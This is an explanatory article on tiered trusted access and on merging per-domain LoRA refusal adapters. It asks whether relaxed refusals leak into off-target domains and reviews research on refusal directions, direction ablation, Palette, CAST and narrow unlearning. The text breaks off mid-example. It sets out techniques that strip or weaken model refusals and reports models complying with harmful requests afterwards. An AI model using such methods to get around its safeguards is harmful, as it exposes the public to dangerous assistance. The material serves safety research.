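# Do merged adapters keep safety boundaries separate? Refusal spillover when fine-tuned weight updates are combined

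## What is a refusal adapter, and what does merging do?

A refusal adapter is a small trained update to a language model's weights that changes whether the model refuses requests in one domain, such as chemistry or hate speech. A developer who has trained several adapters for different domains can merge them, which means adding them together to get one model for a user with clearance in all of those domains. Merging requires no new training, but it is less clear whether the merged model's behavior changes only in those domains or whether it also begins to answer or refuse requests in domains the developer wanted to leave alone.

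### One refusal policy for every user

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text but doesn't give it a refusal policy. The developer then trains it further, on example answers and on ratings of answers, until it complies with ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. This behavior is stored in the model's weights, which are the same for every user. Many developers also use classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block some of them.

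*PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement "one-size-fits-all" and gives the example of a question about an isolate of the Nipah virus. The question may be a security risk if an anonymous user asks it, but it is ordinary work for a vaccine researcher who is developing diagnostics. A model that has only the wording of the question to go on will treat one of them wrongly.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents a benchmark of 542 expert-written prompts. A model should refuse 249 of them for everyone and always answer another 144, which are harmless. The other 149 concern dual-use research, and a model should answer them for verified researchers but refuse them for the general public. A model that treats all users the same will therefore respond wrongly to one of these groups on each of the 149. SecureBio tested 52 models, and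 their refusal rates on the prompts that should be refused for the public ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. When cautious models refused harmless questions, the questions were mostly on subjects closely related to a dangerous topic, and a virologist is likely to work on such subjects.

Moving the threshold for everyone does not solve this. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its public model Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Many security staff also faced high refusal rates across frontier models that summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

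So far, the companies have responded with trusted access, in which a person or organisation proves who they are and gets a less restricted service. Public information about the mechanism suggests two approaches. Anthropic changes the safeguards around a model. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, and *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers vetted security professionals "reduced blocking classifiers" in three tiers. OpenAI has also trained separate models. Its April announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), describes GPT-5.4-Cyber as a fine-tuned version of GPT-5.4 that "lowers the refusal boundary" for legitimate security work. Another cyber model, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, followed in November. For biology, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lets vetted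 organisations use its mainline models for approved purposes such as vaccine development. OpenAI does not explain in the April announcement how it fine-tuned GPT-5.4-Cyber, and neither that announcement nor the guide to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* mentions adapters, so neither is evidence that a company merges refusal adapters in production. The two approaches also carry different risks, because switching off a classifier leaves the weights unchanged, while fine-tuning changes them and can affect any part of the model's behaviour.

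### The adapter

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. Call one of them W. It takes in a vector x of activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) and puts out Wx. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every entry of W. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the usual form of adapter, keeps W fixed and learns an update beside it:

ΔW = BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and developers keep it small, often 8 or 16. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a common size in models with about seven billion weights, has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, B and A together have 65,536, under 0.4% as many. A scaling factor, usually written α/r, sets the strength of the update, and it is 1 in the example below. The developer also chooses which of the model's matrices get an adapter.

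A squeezes the input down to r numbers and B spreads these out again. Take a matrix with three inputs and three outputs and an adapter of rank 1. Suppose that the first input is active on chemistry requests, the second on hate speech and the third on cybersecurity. No real model is this tidy, but the arithmetic is the same. A chemistry adapter might look like this:

```
         [ 2 ]                     [ 2   0   0.2 ]
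B₁A₁  =  [ 0 ]  [ 1   0   0.1 ]  = [ 0   0   0   ]
         [ 1 ]                     [ 1   0   0.1 ]
```

Six numbers determine all nine entries. On a pure chemistry input, (1, 0, 0), A₁ gives 1 and the output shifts by (2, 0, 1). On a hate-speech input, (0, 1, 0), A₁ gives 0 and the output does not shift. On a cybersecurity input, (0, 0, 1), A₁ gives 0.1 and the output shifts by (0.2, 0, 0.1). The developer did not want this last shift. It is small, and whether it changes any refusal depends on the later layers.

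### The merge

Model merging, in the definition of Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, combines the parameters of several networks into a single model without additional training. The merged model costs no more to run than any one of its parts. With adapters the simplest way is plain addition, W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Here is a hate-speech adapter for the same toy matrix, and the sum of the two updates:

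```
         [ 0   1   0.1 ]                  [ 2   1   0.3 ]
B₂A₂  =  [ 0   1   0.1 ]   B₁A₁ + B₂A₂  = [ 0   1   0.1 ]
         [ 0   0   0   ]                  [ 1   0   0.1 ]
```

The chemistry input still shifts the output by (2, 0, 1), and the hate-speech input shifts it by (1, 1, 0), as each did with its own adapter alone. On the cybersecurity input, the two unwanted shifts add up to (0.3, 0.1, 0.1). In a single matrix, merging can do no more than add the adapters' shifts. But a real model has dozens of layers with nonlinear functions between them, so an adapter in a later layer works on activations that adapters in earlier layers have already altered. The merged model's behaviour therefore need not be the sum of the adapters' separate effects, even though their weights add exactly.

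If the developer added the thin matrices instead of the products, the merged update would be (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂), which contains two extra terms, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁. In the toy case, B₁A₂ would trigger the chemistry adapter's output shift on hate-speech inputs.

Weighted averaging multiplies each update by a weight before adding them together, and the weights sum to one. With ten equally weighted adapters, each is applied at a tenth of its strength, which shrinks both the intended and the unwanted changes in refusal. Scaling the average back up to restore the intended change also restores the unwanted one.

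Other methods edit the updates before combining them. TIES (trim, elect sign and merge) drops the smallest entries of each update, picks the sign with the greater total magnitude at each position, and averages only the entries with that sign. DARE (drop and rescale) deletes a random share of the entries and scales up the rest to compensate. Both try to keep updates from cancelling or otherwise interfering with each other. In the toy example, trimming would remove the entries of 0.1 and 0.2 that cause the trouble, but only because they are small. In a real adapter, the entries that cause trouble may not be small.

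Adding adapter weights makes sense because the adapters share a starting point. Two networks trained from different random initializations have their hidden units in unrelated orders, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated features. Song and Zheng explain that fine-tuning from a common model largely keeps each unit in its role. Refusal adapters for one fixed model automatically share a starting point. However, the usual test of a merge is narrower than the one a safety team needs. In the pipeline Song and Zheng describe, the developer evaluates the merged model on all the source tasks, meaning the tasks the separate models were trained for. If those tasks were refusing harmful chemistry requests and hate speech, this test would miss a merged model that did well on both but had become more willing to write malware.

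### Ten adapters or 1,023

Merging reduces the number of adapters a provider has to train. With ten sensitive domains, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 non-empty combinations that a user might have clearance for: ten single domains, 45 pairs and 968 larger sets. Training a separate adapter for every combination would take 1,023 training runs, whereas merging needs only ten. Tan and colleagues make this argument for their Palette system, in which a provider trains one adapter per domain and adds them on demand. Some users could plausibly need combined clearances. Anthropic already runs separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and a pharmaceutical company with its own security team could want both.

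Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, start from the same count and point to a second problem, that rare combinations have too little training data. They avoid merging by training a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, to generate a single adapter for whichever set of safety policies the developer selects.

Merging adapters reduces the amount of training a developer has to do, but not necessarily the amount of testing. Testing the ten adapters individually is enough only if the results predict how the merged models will behave. Otherwise, the developer has to test all 1,013 combinations of two or more adapters.

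### What counts as a preserved boundary

A target domain is one where an adapter is meant to change refusals, and all other domains are off-target. Merging preserves the boundary if refusals change only in the merged adapters' target domains. For example, if a user has clearance in chemistry and hate speech, the merged model may answer more prompts in those two domains, but its refusal rate (the share of prompts it refuses) should stay the same in cybersecurity, biology and every other domain.

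Spillover is any change in refusal in an off-target domain, in either direction. A leak is spillover towards compliance with requests that the model should still refuse. Spillover towards refusal can produce over-refusal, where the model turns down harmless requests. Interference occurs when one adapter changes the effect of another while both are present. It can also happen inside a target domain, where it does not count as spillover. For example, if the hate-speech adapter weakens the chemistry adapter, the model keeps refusing requests from a chemist with clearance.

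Refusal can spill over in a merged model for three reasons. The figures below are invented and show the refusal rate on harmful cybersecurity requests, which neither of the two adapters targets. The additive prediction is the rate the merged model would have if the changes from each adapter alone added up.

| Reason for the leak | Base model | Adapter 1 alone | Adapter 2 alone | Additive prediction | Merged model |
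|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter leaks by itself | 98% | 80% | 98% | 80% | 80% |
| Small leaks accumulate | 98% | 94% | 93% | 89% | 89% |
| The adapters interact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 96% | 70% |

A developer can detect a leaky adapter by testing it before merging, and can then retrain it. Accumulation is easier to overlook because each adapter may pass its own test with a loss of four or five points. Ten such losses could add up to more than 40 points, but the developer can calculate that total in advance. Tests of single adapters can't reveal an interaction, which is the gap between the additive prediction and what the merged model does (26 points in the last row).

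The last row can be explained by the two adapters' effects adding together on the refusal margin, a continuous score of how strongly the model leans towards refusing. A refusal rate counts only whether the model refuses, so it doesn't show changes in the margin that leave the outcome the same. Suppose a prompt has a margin of 1.5 and each adapter lowers it by 1. With either adapter alone, the margin is 0.5 and the model still refuses. With both, the margin is −0.5 and the model complies. If many prompts are like this one, each adapter looks almost harmless by itself, but the merged model complies with many prompts that it would refuse with either adapter alone.

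## Does a model keep separate refusals for separate domains?

A chemistry adapter can change a model's answers about cybersecurity only if it alters something the model also uses for cybersecurity requests. An adapter that weakens refusal for chemistry should weaken it everywhere if one mechanism produces all refusals, but it can leave other domains unchanged if each has its own mechanism. Since 2024, researchers have looked for these mechanisms in the activations of open-weight models. Early evidence pointed to a single mechanism, but later work suggests that some parts of refusal are shared across domains and others are separate.

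### One direction for all refusals

At each token of a prompt, every layer of a model produces a list of activations, typically a few thousand numbers. One can treat the list as a point in space, and a direction in that space is then a fixed pattern of changes to the numbers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction along which harmful and harmless prompts differ. Their method, difference-in-means, averages the activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and subtracts:

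r = (average over harmful prompts) − (average over harmless prompts)

Suppose there were only two activations, and that harmful prompts averaged (5, 2) and harmless prompts (1, 2). Subtracting gives r = (4, 0), so only the first activation separates the groups. Anything that varies equally in both groups, such as prompt length, tends to cancel out. Each layer and token position gives a different r, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best controlled refusal on held-out prompts.

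A difference between averages shows only a correlation, so they also intervened on the activations. When they added r on harmless prompts, the models refused. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the component along r from every activation, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely stopped refusing them. They found such a direction in all 13 chat models they studied, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

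The harmful instructions came from four datasets that mix many kinds of harm. Averaging over the mixture keeps what the kinds have in common and removes the differences, so the method could find a shared component but would miss any separate ones. If the shared component controlled all refusals, an adapter could hardly relax refusals about chemistry alone. But *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) has since reported several independent directions that mediate refusal.

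### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories, using 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones per category. Four categories are domains of harm from the SorryBench benchmark: hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. Others are unrelated to safety, such as requests that leave out information the model needs.

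They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. These are some of the values for Gemma 2 9B:

| | Crime | Inappropriate topics | Professional advice | Incomplete requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Crime | | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Inappropriate topics | | | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Professional advice | | | | 0.47 |

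The directions for the harm domains are much closer to each other than to the one for incomplete requests, but they aren't identical. Squaring the cosine between two directions gives the share of one's squared length that lies along the other. That share is about 84% for the pair hate speech and crime, and 54% for the pair inappropriate topics and professional advice. Sampling noise can't explain the gaps, since fresh draws of prompts from the same harm category gave cosines of about 0.98. The similarity may be somewhat inflated, though. All four harm categories come from one benchmark and share the same harmless comparison prompts, so the directions may also reflect the benchmark's writing style.

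Despite these differences, the directions had nearly the same effect when Joad and colleagues added them to the activations. At high strength, each of the eleven made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones. The researchers describe the directions as acting like a single control knob. The choice of direction mostly affected how Gemma worded the refusal. For example, with the direction for incomplete requests, Gemma answered a question about stealing money by asking for more context.

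Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses almost everything. At a lower strength the differences were larger. The four harm directions made the model refuse between 60% and 82% of harmless prompts, while the four for incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported requests and for questions that treat the model as a person made it refuse about 40%. The harm directions still behaved alike, but Joad and colleagues used the same 200 prompts for every direction and reported only totals, so the experiment can't show whether the hate-speech direction acts more strongly on hate speech than on crime.

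Removing a direction from a model's activations gives better evidence on whether refusals are separate across domains. One test used 47 prompts per category, all of which Gemma had previously refused. After a single direction derived from general safety prompts was removed, refusals fell to zero for hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics, and to 6% for professional advice. Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of the prompts in the four non-safety categories. So refusals in these four harm domains depend on a common component, while refusals for other reasons partly rely on something else.

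Removing the direction for one harm domain did much less. Removing the hate-speech direction turned only 0.4% of Gemma's refusals into answers, or one prompt in a pool of 227 from all eleven categories. The pool included hate-speech prompts, so removing the direction can have had almost no effect on hate speech either, and the result doesn't show that each domain has its own refusal mechanism. Removing the crime direction affected 14% of refusals in Gemma, 39% in Llama 3 8B and 48% in Qwen 7B. Directions built from a mixture of all eleven categories averaged 46%, 38% and 35% over five random draws, a larger effect than the crime direction had only in Gemma. (The paper's summary gives 70% to 87% for mixed directions, but those figures match the best of several ways of choosing the prompts.) How much of the shared component a direction captures seems to depend heavily on which prompts are used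 to build it.

### Features that several harms share

A single direction can blend several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that separates them by learning to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers can often tell what a feature represents, such as violence or drugs, by looking at the text that activates it.

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used this method on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harm, they picked a small set of features with the largest estimated effect on refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in all seven sets, and the others appeared in only some. Suppressing the shared features made the models comply with harmful requests in every category. Suppressing a category's other features had less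 effect, even within that category, and very little in Llama.

That comparison understates the effect of the specific features, because Yeo and colleagues held the common features at their original values during the test. If a feature for drugs works by activating a common refusal feature, this setup blocks its effect. In a second experiment, they suppressed the specific features and let the common ones respond. Activation of the common refusal features fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when they suppressed random features. Yeo and colleagues conclude that features for particular harms act upstream of a common set of refusal features and trigger them.

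Their search was somewhat biased toward this conclusion because they considered only features that point in nearly the same direction as a general refusal direction. They could have missed a domain-specific refusal mechanism that pointed in a different direction.

Joad and colleagues found even more overlap in Gemma 2 9B. For each of their eleven categories, they listed the 1,000 features that best distinguished refused prompts from answered ones. At a middle layer, 893 features were on every list. With only 16,384 features in the dictionary, lists this long probably include many that barely distinguish the prompts, which would exaggerate the overlap. The researchers also measured the features at the last token before the answer. Whether the model will refuse may be largely determined by then, and the features that identify the harm may be more active earlier in the prompt.

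### Recognising a harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared two positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole input, which includes the formatting tokens that a chat model adds to mark the end of the user's turn. They chose these positions because models refused far fewer harmful requests without the formatting tokens.

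To tell harmfulness and refusal apart, Zhao and colleagues used harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the activations for harmful requests that the model answered were close to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the input, they were close to those for other requests that the model answered. The activations for harmless requests that the model refused were close to those for other harmless requests at the first position and other refused requests at the second. The activations therefore reflect harmfulness at the first position and whether the model will refuse at the second. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction had a cosine of only about 0.1.

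Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the answer. For harmless requests, where "No" is correct, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction thus affects the model's assessment of the request, and the refusal direction mainly affects whether the model declines it.

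Distinguishing how a model represents harm from how it refuses reconciles much of the evidence. A model can represent chemistry, hate speech and malware as different harms and still use one mechanism to refuse requests involving any of them. Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions may vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent.

The harm signals aren't fully separate either. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) probed 55 kinds of harm, each with its own direction, and found that the directions span a space with surprisingly few dimensions. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* tracked such directions during the training of Olmo 3 7B and found that they shared a structured space but did not converge on one direction.

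Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, asked what remains of each harm signal without the common part. For each of eleven categories they wrote 100 pairs of similar prompts, such as a plan for growing illegal cannabis indoors and the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. Difference-in-means on these pairs gave a direction v for the category, and a pool of pairs from all categories gave a general harm direction g. They then subtracted the part of v that lies along g:

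category residual = v − (v · ĝ)ĝ

Here ĝ is g scaled to length 1. The residual is orthogonal to general harm, so if refusal depended only on general harm at that layer, adding the residual should have no effect.

They added the residuals to harmless prompts in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. The residuals for hate and harassment and for adult content often made the models judge harmless requests harmful, while about half of the eleven residuals had little or no effect. The residuals ranked very similarly across the models by their effect on judgments of harm, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. Their ranking by effect on refusals varied more, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. Within a single model, the residuals that most increased judgments of harm did not always cause the most refusals. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the hate residual raised judgments of harm by 60.6 percentage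 points but caused refusals on only 1.0% of prompts, while the residual for illegal activity raised those judgments by 5.1 points and caused refusals on 7.1%.

Most residuals also strengthened the general harm signal in later layers more than random orthogonal directions did. So if a chemistry adapter shifts the activations on a cybersecurity prompt along a direction that looks specific to chemistry, later layers can still turn that shift into a change in the general harm signal.

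Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested whether a single activation at the end of a prompt reveals the kind of harm involved. They trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activation's values, to recognise ten categories of harm in Qwen 2.5 7B. On 982 new harmful prompts its average AUROC was 0.937, meaning that it scored a prompt from a given category higher than one from outside it about 94% of the time. From the same position, a linear probe could also predict almost perfectly whether the model would refuse (AUROC 0.992 to 0.996 across seven models).

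But the category probe already reached 0.903 at the first of the model's 28 blocks, where little processing has taken place, so it may largely be detecting topic words. A probe for cookery, sport and tax law would presumably work well too, but that wouldn't mean the model has a separate refusal mechanism for each. A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to decide whether to refuse.

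### What this predicts for merged adapters

A simple formula for the refusal margin makes the predictions easier to compare:

margin = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … − θ

Each h is the strength of one harm signal in the prompt, each w is that signal's weight in the decision to refuse, and θ is a threshold common to all domains. The model refuses if the margin is above zero. For example, if a cybersecurity prompt has a cybersecurity signal of 3, the signal's weight is 1 and the threshold is 1.5, the margin is 3 × 1 − 1.5 = 1.5, so the model refuses.

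A chemistry adapter could make the model answer chemistry requests by lowering the weight on the chemistry signal. If a hate-speech adapter worked the same way, neither would change the cybersecurity prompt's margin of 1.5, and the developer could merge them safely. But the chemistry adapter could instead raise the common threshold by 1. If the hate-speech adapter did the same, the merged model's threshold would rise by 2, which is more than the margin, and it would comply with the cybersecurity prompt even though the model would refuse with either adapter alone.

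If models had no separate harm signals, an adapter could change only the threshold. An adapter strong enough to relax chemistry refusals would then relax refusals in the other domains by itself, and the developer would probably notice before merging. If each domain had its own signal and its own threshold, neither adapter could affect cybersecurity, alone or merged. The evidence from activations suggests that models fall between these extremes, so a domain-specific adapter is possible but training isn't guaranteed to produce one. It also suggests that harm signals are less cleanly separated than in the formula, since they overlap and affect each other in later layers.

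If every training example is a chemistry request with a helpful answer, lowering the chemistry weight and raising the common threshold both fit the data, so training gives little reason to prefer the first, which is safer. Adding requests from other domains that the model should still refuse would penalise raising the threshold. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning often acts on refusal representations that domains share, and that this could explain why training a model to accept unsafe requests in one area sometimes makes it unsafe in others. They leave testing this explanation to future work.

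Zhao and colleagues' own fine-tuning experiment supports the idea only in part. When they trained models to accept harmful requests, the internal harmfulness signal stayed largely the same, so the training had not worked by making the requests look harmless. But they also report little change in the internal refusal signal, so it is unclear what the training did change. Training may be able to change the link between recognising harm and refusing. *HARC* (2026) presents a fine-tuning method that couples the harmfulness and refusal directions to make refusals more robust.

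Interventions on activations are stronger evidence than probes because they change the model's behaviour, but they only loosely resemble what an adapter does. Researchers add or remove a chosen direction, often at a strength well outside the normal range. An adapter changes weights in many layers, and training determines how. It could relax refusals through the common component, through a harm signal or by a route that none of these studies examined. The studies that compare categories of harm mostly used models with two to nine billion parameters. Joad and colleagues warn that larger models may have more redundant circuitry, which could separate domains that smaller models handle together.

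## Does a single adapter stay inside its own domain?

If a chemistry adapter already makes a model more willing to write malware, merging it with a hate-speech adapter is unlikely to fix that. The unwanted effects of the two adapters could cancel, but a developer can't count on it, so the spillover from a single adapter is the baseline for any merged model. Experiments suggest that this spillover is usually modest when the training data include requests the model should keep refusing, but can be very large when they don't.

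### How Palette confines an adapter

The most detailed measurements come from Tan and colleagues' Palette system, which trains one adapter per domain. Palette starts from a refusal direction that isn't specific to any domain, like the one Arditi and colleagues described. When Tan and colleagues removed this direction from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B without training an adapter, the refusal rate fell below 5% in all five domains they tested.

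The adapter has to shift the model away from refusal only in the target domain. Its training data consist of prompts from that domain, prompts from other domains that the model should still refuse, and harmless prompts. Training rewards the adapter for shifting activations away from refusal on target-domain prompts and for reproducing the original activations on all others. A leak is then largely a recognition error, in which the matrix A in ΔW = BA responds to a prompt from the wrong domain.

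Tan and colleagues take two further steps to limit such errors. They choose a direction from a pool of candidates that relaxes refusal in the target domain with little effect on other prompts. They also do a short trial training run, identify the off-target prompts it moves furthest towards compliance, and include those prompts in the real training.

### Average leaks and worst cases

The main test uses GenHarm, a set of 1,186 harmful prompts on violence, hate, disinformation, sexual content and illegal activity. Tan and colleagues trained on a fifth of the prompts and tested on the rest. In Llama 2 7B, the violence adapter cut refusal of violent prompts from 100% to 12.1%. Refusal of hate prompts stayed at 100%, but refusal of illegal-activity prompts fell to 75.9%. The illegal-activity rate fell much further with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers about violence (18.5%) and with a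 method called CAST (3.7%).

Five adapters with four off-target domains each give 20 off-target results per model. These are the average refusal rates:

| Model | Target domain, Palette | Off-target, original model | Off-target, Palette | Lowest off-target result, Palette | Off-target, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.7% | 100% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9% | 99.7% | 90.7% | 81.9% | 38.1% |
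| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.1% | 93.0% | 85.7% | 70.4% | 61.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 11.6% | 96.4% | 91.7% | 75.9% | 64.7% |

Palette removed most refusals in the target domain but also lowered refusal in other domains by an average of 5 to 9 percentage points. The drop was very uneven. In three of the four models, the lowest off-target refusal rate was for illegal activity under the violence adapter, and in Llama 3.1 it was for violence under the illegal-activity adapter. Averaged over the four models, these two adapters lowered refusal in each other's domain by 17 points, compared with 5 points for all other pairs of domains. A developer who looked only at the average for Llama 2 might approve a violence adapter that lets through nearly a quarter of illegal-activity prompts.

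Conditional activation steering (CAST) adjusts a model's activations without changing its weights. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) computes a condition vector for each category of prompt. While the model processes a prompt, CAST compares the activations with that vector and, if the match crosses a threshold, adds or subtracts a refusal direction. The paper mainly tests adding refusals. In Qwen 1.5 Chat, CAST raised refusal of harmful prompts from 45.8% to 90.7%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 0% to 2.2%.

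Separating harmful prompts from harmless ones is probably easier than separating violence from other crimes. Lee and colleagues found that restricting a model to one category worked better when that category's prompts differed more in meaning from the rest. CAST's low figures in the table may therefore be partly due to the task being harder than its usual one.

The fine-tuning baseline is also a weak comparison. Fine-tuning on violence cut Llama 2's score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test, from 47.3% to 25.3%, about what guessing would give. With Palette, the score was 47.2%. The fine-tuned model was so damaged that its results are poor evidence of what careful fine-tuning would do.

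### Leaked answers to expert questions

Refusal rates don't measure the quality of the leaked answers, so Tan and colleagues also used WMDP, a benchmark of expert questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. They selected 590 questions that Llama 2 refused, removed the multiple-choice options and tested adapters for Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the refusal rate, with the share of all questions answered correctly in brackets. Refusals count as incorrect. The last column is for GenHarm prompts.

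| Adapter | Chemistry | Biology | Cybersecurity | General harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% (2%) | 93.3% (5%) | 98.0% (1%) | 99.3% |
| Chemistry | 7.2% (51%) | 75.2% (18%) | 98.7% (1%) | 97.7% |
| Biology | 87.7% (7%) | 10.1% (66%) | 97.5% (1%) | 95.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 93.5% (4%) | 85.4% (11%) | 2.9% (45%) | 85.2% |

The chemistry adapter lowered refusal of biology questions by 18 points but did not change refusal of cybersecurity questions. It also raised the share of biology questions answered correctly from 5% to 18%. The model answered about 25% of the biology questions, so roughly seven in ten of its answers were correct. The proportion was about the same with the biology adapter. The model was therefore giving substantive answers, though the questions it stopped refusing may have been easier ones.

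Chemistry and biology overlap, so spillover between them is unsurprising. The cybersecurity adapter lowered refusal of general harms by 14 points, more than it lowered refusal of chemistry or biology questions, and the reason is less obvious. GenHarm includes illegal activity, which may overlap with hacking, but the table doesn't separate results by type of harm.

Even so, Palette was much more selective than CAST. Across the six off-target combinations of chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, the model answered an average of 7% of questions correctly with Palette and 41% with CAST. Palette also did better in the target domains, where the model answered 54% correctly, compared with 45% for CAST.

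### What controls the leak

The clearest evidence on how to limit leaks comes from experiments in which Tan and colleagues left out parts of the method. They trained a hate adapter for Llama 3.1 8B with and without the hard examples:

| Refusal rate | Hate (target) | Disinformation | Illegal activity | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
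| Full method | 10.3% | 85.7% | 94.4% | 94.7% | 97.6% |
| Without hard examples | 7.5% | 63.2% | 85.2% | 92.6% | 97.6% |

Without hard examples, refusal of disinformation dropped by another 22 points, while refusal of violence didn't change. Hate and disinformation prompts can look alike, as when a prompt asks for false claims about a minority, and random examples may contain few such cases. When Tan and colleagues skipped the search over candidate directions, refusal fell by a further 4 to 8 points in every off-target domain, even though the adapter reduced refusal of hate prompts less.

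Using more off-target prompts increased correct refusals but reduced correct compliance. With equal numbers of target, off-target and harmless prompts, the model refused 92.1% of the prompts it should decline and complied with 89.6% of those it should answer. Doubling the off-target prompts changed these rates to 96.4% and 83.9%, while halving them gave 86.9% and 92.4%.

An adapter can learn a boundary within a single subject if given suitable examples. In one test, a game developer's policy allowed insults against an enemy nation but not against a religion. Palette raised Llama 2's compliance with allowed prompts from 46% to 88%, while refusal of disallowed prompts fell from 97.9% to 95.8%. The set for this role had 98 prompts, so a few errors would change these figures noticeably.

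In most of these tests, the adapter had seen training examples from the same off-target domains. A deployed model will also receive requests from domains missing from its training data. Tan and colleagues approximated this by leaving one off-target domain out of training at a time. Leaving out a domain unrelated to the target didn't change accuracy in most domains, but refusal in related domains dropped when they trained the hate adapter without disinformation examples. The adapter still had examples from the other off-target domains in each run, so this test is milder than deployment.

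Palette was less selective in a model that also takes images. Tan and colleagues tested adapters for six domains in Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, which originally refused every test prompt. Refusal in the target domains fell to 31% on average, and off-target refusal fell to 81%, so the adapters had a weaker effect on their targets and more spillover than in the text models. The hate-speech adapter lowered refusal of physical-harm prompts to 60.7%, and the privacy adapter to 60.8%. Tan and colleagues suggest that the many uninformative image tokens make it harder for a single-layer adapter to work, and that the benchmark's categories overlap and differ in size.

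### Training on the target domain alone

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tested what happens when training includes no examples from other domains. They trained models away from their own refusals in one domain, either cybersecurity or physical safety, and measured refusal in seven. They also stopped training before scores on a sample of MMLU fell by 3%, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for the leaks. These are some of the results for adapters in Mistral 7B:

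| Adapter | Cybersecurity | Physical safety | Bias | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 94.0% | 96.5% | 28.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 6.0% | 64.0% | 94.5% | 28.0% |
| Physical safety | 10.0% | 36.6% | 39.5% | 9.5% |
| Physical safety, with examples from other domains | 69.5% | 40.9% | 56.5% | 18.0% |

(For bias, the score also counts unbiased answers as refusals.)

The cybersecurity adapter also lowered refusal outside its own domain, mainly on physical-safety prompts. The physical-safety adapter lowered refusal in almost every domain, and it lowered refusal of cybersecurity prompts by 57 points, as much as in its own domain. Mushtaq and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen 2.5 7B instead of an adapter, and in that model the physical-safety intervention lowered cybersecurity refusal from 93% to 13%.

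The leaks followed a pattern already present in the original Mistral model's activations. At an early layer, the direction for cybersecurity was most similar to the activations on physical-safety prompts, while the direction for physical safety overlapped with every other domain. With only two target domains, this match is suggestive at best, but a developer could check for such overlap before training anything.

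Adding refusals from the other domains and ordinary harmless examples to the training data fully restored refusal of cybersecurity prompts, but only partly restored the bias and privacy scores. When Mushtaq and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on harmful answers about physical safety and added the same kinds of examples, the bias score returned to 96.0%. However, refusal of cybersecurity prompts rose to 99.0%, above the original 67.0%, so examples meant to prevent a leak can cause spillover towards refusal.

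### Why narrow changes are harder to learn

A toy adapter shows why training on one domain can produce a general change. Its input is two activations, the first active on every harmful request and the second only on chemistry requests. A harmful chemistry request is then (1, 1) and a harmful cybersecurity request is (1, 0). The adapter multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results, and a total of 1 removes refusal completely.

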